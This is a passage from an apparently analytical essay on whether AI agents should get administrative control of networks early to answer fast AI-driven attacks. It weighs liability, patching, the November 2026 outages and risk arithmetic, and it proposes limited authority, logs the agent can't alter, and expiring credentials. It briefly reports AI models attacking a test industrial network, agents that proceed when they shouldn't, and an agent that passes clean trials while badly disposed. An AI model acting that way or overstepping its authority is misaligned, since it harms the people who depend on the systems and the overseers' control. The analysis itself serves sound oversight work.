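Compulsory insurance can correct some of this. If the integrator had to carry €500 million of cover, a fair premium would be about €500,000 a year, and halving the risk would cut it by €250,000. The safeguard would then pay for itself, provided the insurer could check that the firm was using it. But the insurer also has to estimate the risk, and by the rule of three it would need 3,000 years of operation without such a failure to show that the risk was no higher than 1 in 1,000 a year. It would have to rely on tests and guesswork, and would probably charge more or refuse cover.

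Shared models make the problem worse. If 300 agencies each faced this risk independently, losses would average €600 million a year, which a large insurance market could handle. If one flaw in a shared model hit all 300 together, losses would total €600 billion. Insurers try to avoid simultaneous losses. Since 2023, for example, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states.

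A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed that customers may recover little of a large loss. In July 2024 it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, which models such risks for insurers, estimated that the largest American companies alone had direct losses of $5.4 billion, more than CrowdStrike's annual revenue, and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of them. Delta Air Lines claimed losses of over $500 million, but CrowdStrike argued that their contract limited what it owed to a small fraction of that.

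Refunds can be an inadequate remedy. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* records that Deloitte partly refunded a $439,000 report on welfare compliance after academics found invented references in it. A partial refund may be fair for a bad report, but if an agent stopped a country's pensions, refunding the fee would cover hardly any of the damage.

The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and a court can presume the product was defective if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. That gives companies a strong reason to keep good records. But the rules cover injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help a pensioner whose payment came late.

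Public agencies respond weakly to financial liability. If the benefits agency compensates pensioners, it uses taxpayers' money, and its managers keep their salaries. An inquiry that could end their careers would probably worry them more.

Governments end up covering the largest losses whether or not they planned to. The American nuclear industry has had a formal arrangement for this since 1957. Each operator must buy insurance, all of them contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and Congress decides what to do about losses beyond roughly $16 billion. Operators therefore don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents, and the United States relies on licensing and inspection to make them careful. A government that would have to rescue the pension system could likewise set conditions before an agency gives an AI agent control, such as keeping an offline payment file and a log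 the agent can't alter.

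## Whether the speed of attacks justifies handing over control early

Setting up an offline payment file and a log that the agent can't alter takes time, and testing the agent takes much longer. Attacks may come before this work is finished, so some people argue that operators should give agents control now, before meeting the conditions that would normally justify it.

### The argument from speed

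The argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers who use AI move faster than people can respond.
2. AI finds software flaws faster than staff can fix them, so networks accumulate known weaknesses.
3. Agents with administrative control could respond to attacks and install fixes fast enough to close both gaps.
4. The damage they prevented would exceed the damage they caused.
5. So refusing them control is the greater risk.

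Some of the most forceful advocates of handing over control early sell AI security products. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defence contractor, has a range called Vellox. Brad Medairy, the head of the company's national cyber business, says in Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026) that cybersecurity "has become a race against time". His colleague Andrew Turner describes "threats that move faster than any human team can" in Help Net Security's *Booz Allen expands Vellox Suite with AI-driven threat detection platform* (2026). One planned product would find, contain and repair security problems autonomously, but the company says that in another, customers' own staff keep control of governance. Aubley (2026) is blunter in *Autonomous AI Defense*, which is subtitled "It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash".

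A commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and some of its support comes from sources without one. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government agency, expects that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders.

ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* reports that 58% of 105 US federal IT and security officials said in April that their agencies had already deployed or were piloting AI agents. Only 28% were highly confident of doing so securely, and only 36% were confident that their defences could keep up with attackers who use AI, so they have reason to worry whether or not they delegate to agents.

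### How fast attacks move

Premise 1 has fairly good support. Booz Allen says that in 2025 attackers took under 30 minutes on average to spread from the first compromised system to others, and only seconds in the fastest cases. An administrator who is asleep or in a meeting can easily miss an attack that fast.

On 6 October 2026 Booz Allen published the results of tests on industrial equipment. It had built an isolated network in Virginia that resembled a factory's, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the company gave two leading AI models the network's boundaries and some general directions, but no source code or technical documents. The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model got from the outer perimeter into the industrial control zone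 in just over 16 minutes.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a model that first edited the wrong version of the operators' control screen, so nothing changed. The model then checked which version the control room was using and took over that one. It also found a gateway with open, logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified.

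These results don't show that a real factory would be compromised in 16 minutes. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that Booz Allen chose the objectives and environment and didn't name the models, and that the results need independent replication. People also had to approve every exploit and action that could move equipment. In a separate report, Booz Allen says a leading model can go from first access to full control of a network without human direction. But ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* notes that the company released that report together with a product for misleading AI attackers.

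Tests by another security company, Frenos, gave more varied results. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three of ten models produced complete plans for attacking industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers classed as frontier models did so in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Frenos gave the models information about their targets and did not test whether they could carry out the plans.

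Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Over about six months, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI. In an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations, commercial AI identified a water utility's system as a target, but there was no evidence that the attacker reached the system's controls.

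The threat could still get worse quickly. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the whole internet. *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that security experts question how realistic this is. Amodei concluded that developers should slow down, which is almost the opposite of handing agents control early.

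Defenders can also slow attackers down without giving an agent control. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands. Firewalls delayed or blocked some of their actions, and in one run a local setting stopped a model from starting a motor remotely. An operator worried about the 16 minutes should probably change its default passwords first.

### How large the backlog is

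Premise 2 is clearly right about the number of flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies and researchers a specialised Claude model for finding vulnerabilities, and they found more than 129,000 verified ones between April and July 2026, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November security release addressed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier.

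Attackers use very few of these flaws. Researchers had publicly disclosed about 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, were known to have been exploited, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026). Google's threat researchers put the share at 0.2%, perhaps because they used a different period or counting method. Either way, staff don't have to fix everything at once. The 1,363 exploited flaws average about four a day worldwide, and no single organisation runs all the affected software.

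But a flaw gets onto that short list only after somebody has exploited it, which is too late for the first victims. Firms are also slow to fix the flaws on the list. Bloomberg Opinion cites a study that found companies fully fixed only 26% of known-exploited vulnerabilities last year, and says many organisations still normally take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws.

The 26% figure supports the premise, but it describes 2025, before most of the surge in discoveries. The number of new flaws therefore can't be the only reason firms leave dangerous ones open.

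### Which steps agents can speed up

AI has helped more with finding flaws than with writing patches or installing them. When Microsoft tried an AI tool on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, verifying each suspected flaw took about 22 minutes and cost $3.60 on average.

AI can also write patches. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, organisers planted 70 flaws in widely used software, and the competing systems together found 54 and patched 43. Newer models would probably do better, but a patch that removes a flaw in a contest may still break something on a network with a forgotten machine from 2019.

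Installing patches is the slowest part. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that detection has improved but "we don't have a correction system that's equally sped up." An organisation may break its own systems if it installs a fix before testing it properly, but it stays exposed if it spends weeks testing.

Giving an AI agent administrative control would do little to shorten that wait. If a critical patch takes 30 days and a reviewer spends five minutes approving it, the review accounts for about 0.01% of the time. Even if the request waits a day for the reviewer, skipping the review saves only one day of the 30. An agent could save much more time by testing the patch overnight, which requires a realistic copy of the network but not control of the live one.

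Governments can also try to speed up patching without handing it over to AI. In July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which software developers and infrastructure companies coordinate fixes. But in a debate over whether federal agencies should have to patch within days instead of weeks, many experts said shorter deadlines alone probably wouldn't speed up repairs and could sometimes slow them down, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026).

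Premise 3 is much stronger for responding to attacks than for patching, because when stopping an intruder, a five-minute wait for approval takes up nearly a third of the 16 minutes.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 several large organisations suffered outages within a week, and people on both sides of the argument can find support in them.

| Outage | Stated cause | Connection with hurried security patches |
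|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | A hidden defect from a July fix, extra traffic and missing servers | Doubtful, since the fix had been in place for months |
| US air traffic network, 13 November | A router installed while replacing copper lines | None apparent |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | Unconfirmed |
| NSA classified network, 17 November | Routine maintenance, according to the NSA | The director of national intelligence blamed a patch |
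| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | Unconfirmed |

Microsoft's outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026), the company said it had introduced the July fix gradually over several weeks and had seen no problems for more than three months. Its tests had mostly used less powerful machines, on which the defect was less severe.

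About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's Teams service moved its traffic onto the affected servers, which were already missing nearly 14% of their capacity. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), when servers began to fail, software automatically sent their work to the healthy ones, which normally keeps a service running but this time made things worse. At the peak, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. A separate mechanism for containing such failures didn't work either, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

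The air traffic failure started with a minor job in El Dorado, Arkansas. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already installed 68 similar devices elsewhere without trouble. By the rule of three, that record was still consistent with a failure rate of about 4%. In October, a contractor's technician had hit a configuration fault that he couldn't solve. He hit it again on 13 November and installed the device anyway. A faulty cable and an unnecessary default setting then helped flood the network with connection attempts.

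MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the instability reached 17 of the FAA's 22 main en-route control centres. Officials and the contractor's defenders still disagree about who was to blame. The FAA's administrator said there was no evidence of "any AI-related issues" (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*).

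JPMorgan Chase gave fewer details. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced the bank's outage to a software release that morning, but this doesn't establish whether the release was an urgent security fix. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that the NSA attributed its own outage to "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed it to a software patch, but both explanations could be true.

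Several experts told Vicens and Anand that hurried patching had probably contributed to the outages. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov, who co-founded a company that sells autonomous security testing, said that emergency patches often go in without full testing and that the "speed and scale of change is itself a source of failure". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told CBS News that organisations moving this fast can't test as much and so run a greater risk of something going wrong (seemorerocks, 2026, *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*).

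Tangermann (2026) relays a report that unnamed banking and NSA sources, speaking to Congress, blamed patches that people rushed out after AI had found the flaws. The article's title, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, goes too far, because the sources did not blame AI systems running the networks.

Clayton testified that these outages were separate and not a coordinated attack. That is compatible with the experts' view, since separate organisations can all make mistakes under the same pressure. But the evidence that this pressure caused the outages is mostly opinion. Vasant Dhar, also of New York University, says in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* that "no one has fully explained anything".

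Outages may not have increased much in the first place. Rob Karas, an official at CISA, compared the week of the Microsoft and FAA failures with the previous 52 weeks and found outages "up a little bit", according to MeriTalk (2026). But a count like his can miss an increase in the size of outages, because a day without email for millions of people may count the same as a brief fault at a small company.

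Supporters of delegation can fairly say that people caused some of this trouble. Observer describes technology staff whose urgent security work competes with existing projects and new AI projects. An agent could run tests all night, and might have refused to install a device with a known fault. But agents also sometimes go ahead when they shouldn't, which is partly why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

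Opponents can point out that Microsoft's automatic rerouting spread the failure faster than people could stop it, and that clean records misled both Microsoft and the FAA. An agent that installed patches twice as fast, without better testing, would probably cause more outages like these.

### What the gamble is worth

Premise 4 compares two risks, and the result depends on how likely and how costly each one is. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the benefits agency has a 10% chance each year of an intrusion that costs $50 million, an expected loss of $5 million a year. An agent with full control cuts that chance to 4%, which lowers the expected loss from intrusions to $2 million, but has a 5% chance each year of causing a $20 million outage, which adds $1 million. The total expected loss is then $3 million, so the agent saves the agency an expected $2 million a year.

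Now add a rare failure, in which the agent destroys the pension records and their backups at a cost of $10 billion. If the yearly chance of this is p, the agent is worth having only if

p × $10 billion < $2 million

p < 1 in 5,000.

Nobody can show that p, the annual probability of such a failure, is as low as 1 in 5,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 15,000 years of operation without such a failure, or 50 years at each of 300 agencies whose failures were independent.

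A supporter of delegation might reply that nobody can show that p is higher either, but p would need to be only slightly higher to cancel the $2 million gain. After 1,000 clean trials, the managers in an earlier example still saw a 1.9% chance that their agent was badly disposed. If such an agent had about a 1% chance each year of causing the disaster, that alone would be enough.

The $10 billion figure may be too high for one agency. The shipping company Maersk lost $250 million to $300 million in the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The Anderson Economic Group estimated that Microsoft's outage cost the economy about $7 billion. If the rare failure costs $1 billion, the threshold becomes 1 in 500, and it would still take 1,500 years without such a failure to show that the agent meets it.

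A fair comparison must also include the disasters the agent prevents. If one intrusion in 500 turns into a $10 billion loss, having fewer intrusions saves another $1.2 million a year. The threshold for disasters caused by the agent then rises to 1 in 3,125.

More frequent attacks raise the threshold further. Suppose the chance of an intrusion triples to 30%, and the agent still prevents 60% of them. Leaving aside intrusions that turn into disasters, the agent now saves $8 million a year, and the threshold is 1 in 1,250. The case for delegation is four times as strong as before, but the agency would still need 3,750 clean years to show that the agent meets the threshold.

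### Delegating only what has to be fast

The benefits agency has options between full control and no control, which the argument from speed leaves out. It could give the agent limited authority and keep permissions, logs and backups out of the agent's reach. This might prevent slightly fewer intrusions than full control but also cause fewer outages.

| | No agent | Full control | Limited authority |
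|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a $50 million intrusion | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Yearly chance that the agent causes a $20 million outage | None | 5% | 3% |
| Expected yearly cost, without the rare failure | $5 million | $3 million | $3.1 million |

Full control now saves only $100,000 a year more than limited authority, so it is the better choice only if it adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of the $10 billion failure. If limited authority were much less effective and cut intrusions only to 8%, it would cost $4.6 million a year. Full control would then save $1.6 million a year more than limited authority, but it would still have to add less than 1 in 6,250 to the yearly chance of that failure to be the better choice.

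The Australian Signals Directorate also favoured limited authority in its advice of 24 July 2026, published just after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It repeated the Five Eyes advice to start with low-risk tasks, have people approve high-impact actions and widen an agent's authority only gradually. It did not argue that only AI systems can respond fast enough to attacks by other AI systems.

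The agency can sort its work by how long each job can wait:

- Isolating an infected office computer can't wait, and staff can easily reverse it. The agent could do this alone, with a limit of perhaps 20 computers an hour.
- Installing a security patch can usually wait a few hours. The agent could test it overnight and a person could approve it in the morning.
- Deleting a backup can almost always wait, so the agent doesn't need permission to do it.

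The limit on isolating computers matters because an attacker might fake signs of an intrusion to make the agent disconnect healthy ones. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't disconnect the payment servers without approval. Physical equipment requires even more care, since disconnecting it suddenly can itself be dangerous.

An attacker might start with the systems that the agent can't touch. The agency could prepare for this with software that disconnects the backup server from the network when it detects certain signs of attack. The software's response would be fixed, like a protective relay's. A false alarm would delay a backup without deleting any existing ones.

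Managers may still decide during an attack that the agent needs more authority. They could give it credentials that expire after six hours unless a named person renews them. Without an expiry time, the agent might keep its emergency powers long after the attack because nobody remembered to remove them.
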